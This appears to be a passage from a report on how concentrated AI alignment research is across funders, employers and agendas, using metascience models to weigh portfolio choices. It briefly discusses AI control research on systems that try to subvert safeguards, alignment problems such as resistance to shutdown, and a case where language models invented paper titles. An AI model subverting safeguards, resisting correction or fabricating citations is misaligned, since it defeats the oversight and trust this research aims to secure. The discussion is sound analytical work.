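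This is good evidence against routinely giving the largest laboratories more, at least in North American biomedicine, which accounts for much of the research. It is weaker evidence that large grants cause low returns. Ten of the 24 studies that Aagaard and colleagues found on funding and performance report only simple correlations, which can't rule out that some large grants went to projects that were expensive for good reasons. Most of the studies also measure performance by publications or citations, which can miss a program's most valuable results. For example, Azoulay and Li describe in *Scientific Grant Funding* how NIH-funded research from the 1960s to the 1980s identified the gene mutation behind a form of leukemia. Scientists at Novartis later used this work to develop Gleevec, a remarkably effective treatment.

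The studies also compare grants and laboratories, whereas a planner dividing a field among rival approaches compares programs. If a funder gave ten laboratories $300,000 each to pursue the same program, the money would be dispersed by the studies' standards, but the field would be concentrated on one program. Conversely, one very large grant could keep an unpopular program above its critical mass. Diminishing returns to a laboratory's size are a reason to build a program from several medium-sized laboratories, but they don't show how many programs to support.

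### Independent teams and reliable results

A small circle of laboratories may also produce less reliable findings. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, using 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They compared each claim with results from a large set of automated experiments. Claims that appeared in a single paper held up 19 percent more often than chance, compared with 45.5 percent for claims with very strong support, from about seven papers on average.

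Danchev and colleagues also looked more closely at 2,493 claims that had support from several papers. They scored each claim on how little its papers overlapped in authors and, separately, in methods, with less overlap earning a higher score. The odds that a claim held up were about six times as high at the top of either scale as at the bottom. If a claim at the bottom had a 50 percent chance of holding up, one at the top would have about an 86 percent chance. Claims from centralized communities, where a few authors contribute to many of the papers and the teams use similar methods, held up less often.

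Papers with authors in common agreed more often, 98.9 percent of the time compared with 88.9 percent for papers by separate teams. The automated experiments suggest that some of this agreement comes from people repeating their own errors, though the figures alone could also mean that experienced teams make fewer mistakes. It may also be that real effects are easier for separate teams to find and publish. Independence would then be partly a result of a claim's truth, and making teams work separately would help less than the odds suggest. If separation does help, even a sole funder could arrange it by paying different teams to test the same claim by different methods.

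## How concentrated alignment research is

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. But the field also has dozens of employers and more than seventy research agendas, so it looks less concentrated by those measures.

Most of the available figures cover AI safety as a whole, which includes policy work, computer security and the training of newcomers as well as alignment research. Few funders report alignment separately, so the totals for alignment alone must be lower, by an unknown amount.

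### Money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated November 1), from the grant platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
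| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient's share falls from 72 percent to 54 percent. Some money is counted twice because some of these funders give to others on the list, but Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the totals.

The fall in Coefficient's share is uncertain and may have little to do with alignment. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Its program also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis focuses mainly on governance, international cooperation and building up the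 field in Asia and Europe. Without these three funders, Coefficient's share is 76 percent in 2025 and 71 percent in 2026.

For the years since 2024, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower series that covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of the previous year. (Across all causes, including global health and farm animals, it directed just over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).)

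No complete list of funders exists for 2024, but rough figures are available for three older funders besides Coefficient: Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund (which closed in August 2026 and has a successor). Coefficient's share of the four funders' combined funding was roughly 70 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in both 2025 and 2026. These three have therefore not caught up with Coefficient, and its share of all funding fell because other funders arrived or grew.

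Coefficient is also making larger grants with fewer people involved in each. Most of its global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than the combined amount that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the next two funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

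These totals leave out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could be large. If we assume that the four companies discussed in the next section spend an average of $1 million a year on each of their 373 safety staff, excluding most computing costs, they spend about $370 million. Adding that to the 2026 total would lower Coefficient's share to 45 percent.

Government money is even harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, but some comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private foundations. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university groups about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and robustness. The British fund is smaller than the amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone expects to give in 2026. Governments therefore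 seem to provide only a small share of alignment grants, though they also pay for the institute's own staff and for academics whose work no AI safety tally includes.

### People

In September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time on technical safety at organizations known for it, and about 490 on policy, governance and advocacy. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical workforce has roughly doubled in three years, while Coefficient Giving's spending has grown sixfold in two. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

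These numbers come from a list of organizations and estimates based on their websites. They leave out most Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without calling it that. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the center has about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The list also has errors in the other direction, such as including Apart Research twice.

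The counts are least certain for AI companies. The list includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15 percent of the technical total. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) counts 373 people working on safety at four companies, or 3.4 percent of their staff, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It does not define a safety role, and its count may combine alignment researchers with people who moderate content or write policy. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* arrives at a third figure by including the teams that train models to follow instructions and behave acceptably, which it puts at more than 500 people "in some sense".

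Companies employ between a seventh and a half of the people doing technical safety work, depending on which figure one accepts. Their publications don't show which figure is right. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the safety share of everything on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of publications, but a blog and an index of papers are different kinds of record, and neither includes work that a company keeps private.

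Company teams can also shrink quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024. Governments employ far fewer technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute has about 50, the most of any organization on the 2025 list but only 8 percent of the list's total.

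### How many funders, employers and agendas there are in effect

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If funder i supplies a share sᵢ of the money, the index is

H = Σ sᵢ²

H is the chance that two dollars picked at random come from the same funder. The effective number of funders, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same H. Five equal funders have an H of 0.2 and an effective number of 5. If one of the five supplies 80 percent of the money and the others 5 percent each, H is 0.65 and the effective number is about 1.5.

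The table applies this to the figures for money and staff, and to 772 papers and posts that Arb Research sorted by agenda.

| What one counts | Number on the list | Largest share | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money by funder, 2025 | 8 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Philanthropic money by funder, 2026 | 13 | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Technical staff by employer, 2025 | 66 | 8% | 0.03 | about 30 |
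| Papers and posts by broad heading, 2025 | 7 | 29% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Papers and posts by agenda, 2025 | 74 | 7% | 0.02 | 42 |

By this measure, AI safety has the equivalent of three funders and about thirty employers. The employer figure is sensitive to the count of company staff. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have 85 each, the effective number of employers falls to about 13. The employers are also less independent than their number suggests, because many of the nonprofits depend on the same funder.

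The last two rows use the same papers and differ only in how finely the papers are divided. Alignment research has four or five programs if two ways of interpreting a model count as variants of one approach, and about forty if they count as rivals. The index can't show which count is right. It also treats every pair of agendas as equally different, so forty agendas would get the same result whether or not a single problem could make them all fail.

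### What people work on

For its third annual review, Arb Research went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers) and a year of Twitter. It spent about two hours on each agenda.

| Heading | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring models, mostly without examining their internals | 222 | 29% |
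| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations of what models can do and tend to do | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% |
| Many AI systems together, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Three headings account for almost four-fifths of the output. The largest agendas within them are attacks on current models to see how they misbehave (57 items) and sparse coding, an attempt to break a model's internal activity into features people can understand (44 items). AI control has 22 items, agent foundations has 10, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, has 6.

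The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how many people work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on training models to behave acceptably, but only 18 of its 772 items cover this work, because companies do most of it and publish little. The review also omits policy, misuse and most work close to products, and its editors say it mostly captures work that is easy to turn into a paper. An agenda may not appear at all in its first year, when its ideas are still unclear.

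The staffing figures give a rough check. About 20 percent of technical staff work at organizations known mainly for interpretability, 16 percent at organizations that run evaluations, and 1.3 percent at those devoted to agent foundations, which matches that agenda's share of papers. But each organization gets only one label, so all 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, whatever they work on. Agent foundations lost more than half its staff in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its ten-person technical program. Eight people at three organizations remained in September 2025, not counting anyone working alone or at a university.

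Grants by agenda are the least well documented. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) reports that evaluations and benchmarks received 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024. Those grants totaled $28 million, while Open Philanthropy says it committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The public database is still incomplete, since it omits the grant to Resolution. That grant is almost six times as large as all the recorded technical grants of 2024 combined, so a single decision can now change how the field's money is divided among agendas.

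### Shared assumptions and shared models

Two agendas can have different names, staff and funders and still depend on the same assumptions about AI. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists what has to be true for each agenda to work. Inoculation prompting, for example, encourages mild misbehavior during training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general. Its entry lists about a dozen conditions, including that progress is smooth, that models can't easily deceive people without practice and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. The entry on steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, lists the same conditions almost word for word.

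The repeated wording shows that the reviewers reused a template, and the researchers might describe their assumptions differently. But if the overlap is real, it lowers the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. Suppose the shared assumptions hold with probability 0.5 and that, if they do, each agenda independently succeeds with probability 0.6. Each agenda then has a 0.3 chance overall. The chance that at least one of ten such agendas succeeds is just under 0.5, compared with 0.97 for ten fully independent agendas with the same 0.3 chance each.

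The review also compares agendas with a list of core alignment problems that the researcher known as davidad drew up in 2023. It finds them spread unevenly, with 24 addressing the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 addressing the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist being shut down or changed. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a problem with fewer agendas may simply need fewer, as Kitcher's return functions imply.

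Much of the field also studies the same kind of system. Most of the work under the three largest headings involves testing, training or examining current language models. These are the obvious models to study because people use them and companies are likely to build the next ones in a similar way. But the review describes one small agenda that starts from the worry that future AI might run on something quite different from today's networks. In that case, methods that read or steer a model's internal signals would not transfer, and interpretability and steering would lose much of their value together. None of these counts includes the model families or benchmarks each paper used, so nobody can calculate from them how many results depend on, say, the same two open models.

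Parts of the field also share assessors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Based on 2025 figures, these groups employ about 15 percent of the field's technical staff. Using four assessors is safer than using one, and OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on a waiting period. But if other companies chose the same four, a blind spot shared by all four groups would affect the whole industry.

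### Training, forums and people who change sides of the table

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a community with its own ways of producing and judging knowledge. They trace how its central ideas spread through career advice, online forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. According to an earlier abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members of this community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. Counting employers would make these people look independent of one another even if they learned the subject from the same forum.

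Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building the AI safety field outside universities, researchers escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Both claims are plausible, but they concern how ideas travel. They don't measure how similar researchers' beliefs are, since people who read the same forum can disagree on it.

Training is probably a stronger influence. Short research fellowships are the usual way into technical work, and they expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field in 2025. Many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10 percent founded organizations. In Sakamoto's simulations, the best funding policy depended on the share of newcomers who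 came from outside a field. No figure exists for that share in alignment, but a field that trains most of its own entrants is closer to the case where few come from outside. The fellowships do differ in what they look for, so an applicant rejected by one may suit another.

Some people also have ties to more than one funder. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and the program's advisory board includes the founder of another fund on Manifund's list. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million for the first round of a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supports both of those funds too. Counting Moskovitz's contributions to them as part of Coefficient's total raises Coefficient's 2026 share only from 54 to 56 percent, so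 overlapping donors matter less for how concentrated the money is than for whether funders form their opinions independently.

Timaeus, an interpretability group, shows how these connections can work. It began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people to whom Manifund had delegated grant decisions, according to *Regranting in 2026* (2026). One of them was Ryan Kidd of MATS. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. Small funders making their own judgments found a group that the largest funder later supported on a much larger scale, but the merger also reduced two research organizations to one.

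### Evidence of variety

A field in which everyone agreed would not produce 74 distinguishable agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is similarly broad, ranging from estimates of the risk of losing control of AI to formal checks that a system does what its designers specified. (A list of priorities shows what its contributors think deserves work, and not how much of it anyone is doing.)

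Some funders also divide their decisions among people who judge separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve recommenders in 2026, and about 40 others each control between $400,000 and $500,000 for faster grants. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to 89 organizations in 2025, with 86 percent of it going to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Manifund's own platform together expect to move about $117 million in 2026, which is substantial by 2024 standards but only 6 percent of the philanthropic total.

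There is good evidence that funding for alignment research is concentrated, but mixed evidence that the research is a monoculture, in which most work would fail together. There are many agendas, but they fall under three headings, and some seem to depend on the same guesses.

### AI as a source of sameness

Researchers in every field now use AI to find literature, write code and suggest ideas. If they all consult similar systems, their work may become more alike even if they don't talk to each other.

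Hao, Xu, Li and Evans studied the effect of AI use across the natural sciences, with data from about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent, apparently because AI draws people toward questions with plenty of data. Most of the papers predate chatbots. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, so the individual gains may not all be due to AI. The narrowing fits Kitcher's account of crowding, because each scientist benefits from choosing questions that the tools handle best, but the community as a whole covers fewer topics.

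In alignment research, that pressure would favor work that a computer can score quickly, such as attacks on current models. It might also help some theoretical work, because software can check proofs. It would help least with agendas whose main difficulty is deciding what to prove or measure.

Using several models offers limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A funder that asked five models to assess a proposal would therefore get fewer than five independent opinions.

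AI could also narrow a field if models tend to reuse existing ideas or to rate proposals like their own above better ones by people. If an institute used one such model to propose experiments and another to choose among them, the first might not generate an unusual idea, and the second might reject it in favor of more familiar ones even if a person proposed it.

Neither Hao and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured alignment research directly, but language models have already affected maps of the field. The 2025 staff count used Google's Gemini to help find organizations before a person checked their websites, so any group that Gemini missed was less likely to be included. Longterm Wiki also used a language model to check the 68 percent figure for evaluations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* used language models for part of the work. A reader from the company AE Studio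 found that three papers listed there under the company's agenda, "Neglected Approaches", had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not exist.

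## What the models imply for funding alignment research

A large funder could move much of alignment research to different agendas within a few years. It should know what simulations can justify before it bases such a decision on one. Philosophers disagree about this, and nobody seems to have tested any of these models on alignment research.

### What a simplified model can justify

Some models only have to show that something is possible. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that words cannot get their meanings by convention unless people already share some conventions of language. Brian Skyrms then built models of learning and evolution in which signals acquire shared meanings without any prior conventions. Rosenstock and colleagues call this "how-possibly" modeling, where unrealistic assumptions do no harm because one possible case is enough. They read Zollman's work on communication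 as "how-potentially" modeling, which describes an effect that might occur among real scientists. Such a model is a reason to look for the effect, and a stronger one if the effect persists when the assumptions change.

In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) asks instead whether we know the conditions under which a result holds. Zollman's first simulations didn't show when his warning about sharing results applies. Later work found that it applies only when the problem is hard, nothing else (such as caution or stubbornness) keeps the community diverse, and work on one theory reveals nothing about its rival.

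The last condition often fails in alignment research. A team that examines a model's internals may find that a rival team's training method only hides bad behavior. Šešelja describes a simulation of this kind of criticism, in which researchers explore a map of arguments, some of which count against the rival theory. Researchers who knew only part of the map could mistake a flawed theory for a sound one, and the best-connected communities did best under a variety of conditions. Zollman's warning therefore applies better to an agenda that only its own supporters test, as may be true of agent foundations.

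The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes three ways to check whether a model's result is robust, which are changing the parameter values, changing the assumptions about how agents behave, and rebuilding the model in a different framework. But a robust result can still be irrelevant. In an exchange with Rubin in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Šešelja gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighborhoods separate because residents prefer not to be heavily outnumbered. The result holds under many changes to the model, but institutional racism may explain much more of the segregation in real cities.

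The same could be true of the finding that a community should explore several approaches. It holds in many models, but nearly all of them assume that researchers will recognize the better approach if they gather enough evidence. Varying the number of researchers or the shape of their network doesn't test that assumption.

### Critics and defenders

In *What's wrong with social simulations?*, Arnold (2014) argues that most simulations of social life are useless because their builders never compare them with reality. He cites a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles published between 1998 and 2008. In 65 percent of them, the modelers had not fully checked both the mechanism and the results against the real system. Only 16 percent told readers where to find the model, and errors like those in Weisberg and Muldoon's program are harder to catch when readers can't find it. Arnold (2019)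 still considers large parts of the field prescientific.

The survey covered subjects from business to traffic and the military, so its figures are not an estimate for models of science. But the criticism applies to those too. Pesonen observes that advice about how to organize science usually involves a prediction, yet nobody has calibrated or validated the current models against data, and that Thicke has questioned how accurately they represent science. (Harnagel's calibrated funding model is a partial exception.)

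Arnold accepts Schelling's model because researchers can survey people about how many neighbors of another color they would tolerate, and a small error in the answer would hardly change the result. By that standard, the models of credit do fairly well, since Hill and Stein measured how much credit a scientist loses by coming second. The models of critical mass do badly because nobody has measured how many people an alignment agenda needs, and a small error in that number can reverse the recommendation.

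Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) reply in *The computational philosophy* that whether a false assumption matters depends on what the model is for. Even someone who doubts Zollman's results has learned from them to ask whether sharing information might backfire in a particular case. They add that decisions sometimes can't wait for validation, as when governments had to respond to COVID-19 before models of it had been validated. People who propose science policies without a model also rely on beliefs about how scientists respond to incentives, but they rarely state these beliefs, which are no easier to test than a model's assumptions.

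Rubin gives two practical uses for untested models. One is to find counterexamples to plausible beliefs. Holman and Bruner did this for the belief that industry money biases science only by corrupting researchers. The other is to find ways a policy could backfire. For example, a funder might reward demographically diverse teams. If teams lack diversity partly because people leave collaborations that treat them unfairly, the grants may draw more people into those collaborations and leave the field less diverse later. In her reply, Šešelja agrees that a model whose agents behave plausibly can suggest hypotheses worth investigating, but thinks acting on its results requires more evidence.

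The defenders are right that a funder can't avoid relying on some model, since even giving everything to one agenda assumes something about returns. But this only justifies using models to find out which facts matter, not applying a 57/43 split from an example to a budget. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) describe models in this field as argumentative devices, whose users often draw conclusions that the model alone doesn't support. To draw conclusions about alignment funding, a funder would also need to know how well alignment research fits the models' assumptions.

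### Whether the field can recognize success

If an alignment method can pass every test on today's systems and still fail on later ones, funding more research agendas may only produce more methods that look successful.

Suppose the favorite agenda has a 0.6 chance of producing a working method and its rival a 0.3 chance, at most one of them can work, and the field can fully staff both. Both teams deliver a method in any case. The field tests the favorite's method first and adopts the first one that passes. A working method always passes, while a flawed one passes with probability f. The field then adopts a working method with probability

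0.6 + 0.3(1 − f)

With perfect tests, the chance that the field adopts a good method is 0.90 if it divides its effort, compared with 0.60 if everyone works on the favorite. The chance with divided effort falls to 0.75 if flawed methods pass the tests half the time, and to 0.63 if they pass nine times in ten, because a good method from the rival is useless if the field has already adopted a bad one from the favorite.

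Better tests and more agendas therefore make each other more valuable. If everyone works on the favored agenda, better tests can show that its method is flawed, but the field will have no other method to use. Work on evaluations should also not be counted as just one more rival agenda, because part of its value is in helping the field choose correctly among the others.

### When several agendas must succeed

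Most of the models assume that one successful program is enough. This would be true of alignment if a single training method could reliably give a system the right aims. But the field may also need a way to check what the system has learned, and safeguards in case the check is wrong.

The difference is large in the example where each program needs 40 of the 100 researchers (k = 0.4). If the programs succeed independently and only one needs to succeed, splitting the community gives a 0.72 chance of success, compared with 0.60 for concentrating on the favorite. If both need to succeed, splitting gives a 0.18 chance (0.6 × 0.3) and concentrating gives zero.

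Needing both also changes who should get the people. Let g₁(n) and g₂(N − n) be the fractions of their ceilings that the two programs reach. The chance that both succeed is

p₁ · p₂ · g₁(n) · g₂(N − n)

If both programs must work, the ceilings p₁ and p₂ multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best split. Programs that respond to added researchers in the same way should each get half, even if one is far more promising. If one responds more slowly, it should get more. In the example with diminishing returns, the rival with a k of 0.002 should get 69 of 100 people if both programs must work, compared with only 21 if at most one can.

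Correlation between agendas helps when all of them are needed, because they must succeed together, whereas a funder who needs only one wants agendas that would fail for different reasons. If the rival in the k = 0.4 example can work only where the favorite works, the chance that both succeed rises from 0.18 to 0.30.

Real alignment plans probably combine the two cases. A very good training method might be enough on its own, or a weaker one together with monitoring. Before comparing proposals, a funder can list the combinations it believes would work. An agenda that appears in every combination should get money even if its prospects look poor. An agenda that can only replace a better-staffed one is easier to cut.

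### Deadlines and switching

Kitcher assumes that the best split is the same for a deadline of one year as for a deadline of ten. This is unlikely if progress depends on the total years of work. If k is 0.05 over ten years but only 0.005 over one, the community of 100 with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 should split 57/43 when it has ten years, but everyone should join the favorite when it has one. Splitting becomes worthwhile once the deadline is more than about 17 months away if at most one program can work, or two and a half years away if the programs succeed independently.

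A short deadline also rules out some ways of preserving diversity, such as the sparse network that took 1,977 rounds to agree instead of 20. Francetich's patient manager waits for disappointing results from the favorite before trying an alternative, but a funder with little time has to start any second agenda early.

How early funders need to support an agenda depends on how fast it can grow. If each experienced researcher can train one newcomer a year, a group of ten becomes forty in two years, while a group of two needs more than four years to reach forty. This head start matters less if AI systems come to do most of the work and can move between agendas immediately. Even then, someone would need to know the agenda well enough to direct these systems and judge their work.

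### Whether funders make the same mistakes

The five funders in the earlier example could do better than one because they made their mistakes separately. In alignment research, several funders share donors, advisers or sources of ideas. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n funders make errors of similar size and each pair's errors have correlation r, the average of their judgments is as accurate as the average of

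n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five funders are worth 1.7 independent ones and thirteen are worth 1.9. However many more join, they will never be worth more than two. At a correlation of 0.1, thirteen funders are worth almost six.

Nobody knows the real correlation, but a funder could estimate part of it by having advisers score the same proposals separately before discussing them. If the scores hardly differ, another adviser with the same background would add little, even if the scores are right. An adviser trained elsewhere would be more useful, if their judgment is reasonably good.

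### What each mechanism favors

| Mechanism | What it favors | When |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Several agendas | Any one would be enough, and the largest is already well staffed |
| Critical mass | Fewer, larger bets | The field can't fully staff several agendas before the deadline |
| Competition for credit | Letting researchers choose for themselves | Small groups can make progress, and people recognize a real result |
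| Early convergence | Protecting minority agendas for a time | Results are noisy, and only an agenda's supporters test it |
| Cost of isolation | Sharing results openly | Nearly always, and especially with a deadline |
| Reviewers' caution | Reserving some grants for unfamiliar work | Much of the problem is unexplored |
| Correlated judgment | More funders or advisers who judge independently | An agenda needs only a modest share of the money |

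Some of these considerations conflict. The risk of early convergence is a reason to protect unpopular agendas, but each agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, which is a reason not to protect ten of them with three people each. A funder can address both concerns by protecting two or three and giving each enough people to make progress. The protection should have an end date, because the models support diversity only until there is enough evidence to choose between approaches. It would help to agree at the start on what result would justify more money, since supporters of a struggling agenda can always find reasons to continue.

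The case against restricting communication is stronger than most of the others. In a preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues wrote that only robust results should guide real-world advice and called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published paper, they conclude only that their results should somewhat lower confidence in the benefits of isolation. Funders can also support exploration much more easily than they can control what people read.

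### Arguments for a wider portfolio

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the most influential approach to studying existential risks, which include human extinction, relies on an unrepresentative moral outlook and neglects established methods of risk assessment. They want the field to diversify and to make its policy recommendations more democratic.

The critics object to shared assumptions, so the number of agendas doesn't answer their complaint. An agenda that rejects the doubtful assumption would help. The models support this part of the argument when the success of any one agenda would be enough. They don't support funding every critic, because an agenda with almost no chance of success adds almost nothing, however original it is. The case for democracy is separate, since people affected by a decision may deserve a say in it whether or not this improves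 the research.

In *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Adrian Currie argues that research on existential risk needs creativity, which science's present incentives don't encourage. He calls a science well adapted if its incentives suit the problem it faces. His argument fits Avin's simulations of cautious reviewers and O'Connor's of cautious laboratories.

Currie's idea of a well-adapted science also limits the argument. Creative work often takes years to produce useful results, so a field that expects its deadline in two years should do less of it than one that expects it in twenty. A funder unsure about the deadline could reserve some money for unfamiliar work and review the share each year.

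Dung and Mai's argument for using techniques whose failures are less correlated is the most direct case for a wider portfolio in alignment. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument is harder to apply, because people can usually tell that two agendas use different methods but not that they would fail in different circumstances. Funders could start by asking each team what would have to be false for its work to be useless, and comparing the answers.

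### Arguments for focus

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued for AI control in *The Case for Ensuring That Powerful AIs Are Controlled* (2024). They argued that, without fundamental research breakthroughs, companies could make early transformative systems safe enough to use even if those systems were trying to subvert the safeguards.

If they are right, control has a high ceiling, and a funder should make sure that it reaches that ceiling. But this may not require putting everyone on control, because an agenda that needs no breakthroughs may soon reach the point where more people add little. Control is also meant for early systems. If it mainly gives researchers time to work on more capable ones, the field needs both kinds of work, because concentrating on control would leave nobody to use that time.

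In his 2025 post *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth argued that the more likely route to disaster was people relying on early AI systems to solve alignment for stronger AI and accepting solutions that looked good but were wrong. He thought this was more likely than deliberate subversion by the early systems. In the terms of the earlier example, he expects f to be high. That is a stronger reason to spend more on telling good solutions from bad ones than to fund many agendas, since the field would have trouble recognizing which agendas had succeeded.

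Others want the work to happen inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable models, because some problems may appear only in them. This is an argument from critical mass. If an agenda needs a frontier model and a lot of computing power, twenty small teams without them can't replace one team that has both. The argument is strong for research on how large models behave, but much weaker for mathematical theory or for methods that researchers can develop on small models.

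Anthropic also described its research as a portfolio intended to cover both easy and hard versions of the alignment problem. A single organization can hedge only among the options it has thought of. A company also has a commercial interest in concluding that its models are safe, so other people should choose at least some of the tests. Giving outside researchers access to frontier models would provide the equipment they need without leaving the choice of agendas to the companies.

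### A funder choosing between one agenda and three

Suppose a funder can pay 60 researchers for five years. It can put all of them on its favorite agenda, which has a ceiling of 0.4, or put 20 on each of three agendas with ceilings of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Returns are S-shaped, as in Kitcher's model. Unless otherwise stated in the table, the agendas succeed or fail independently, one success is enough, researchers recognize a working method, and nobody else funds these agendas.

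| What turns out to be true | One agenda | Three agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Each agenda needs 20 people to reach its ceiling | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Each needs 40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Each needs 60 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Each needs 20, but all three depend on an assumption with a 0.5 chance of being true | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Each needs 20, but flawed methods pass the tests nine times in ten | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Each needs 20, and all three must succeed | 0 | 0.02 |
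| Each needs 40, and others already have 40 people on the favorite | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Which option is better depends on how many people an agenda needs, and the two are equal at about 39 people. A shorter deadline raises the number needed. If progress depends on total years of work and the funder has half as much time, an agenda that needed 20 people now needs 40, so the case in the first row becomes the case in the second.

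Three agendas are still the better choice given the shared assumption and the poor tests, but most of their advantage disappears. The funder could also do something that isn't in the table: drop the third agenda and pay those 20 people to improve the tests. If flawed methods then passed only half the time, the chance of adopting a working method would be 0.49 instead of 0.42.

In the last row, the favorite is already fully staffed, so 60 more people on it achieve nothing. Putting all 60 on the second agenda would give 0.58, better than spreading them over three. A funder that ignores what others pay for can therefore pick the wrong agenda, even when concentrating on one is the best strategy.

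The funder could also back two agendas. If each agenda needs 40 people, two agendas with 30 each give a 0.51 chance of success, well above the figures for one and three in the table. Two is also the safest number when the funder doesn't know how many people an agenda needs. If the number needed is equally likely to be 20 or 60, the chance of success is 0.45 with two agendas, 0.44 with three and 0.40 with one.

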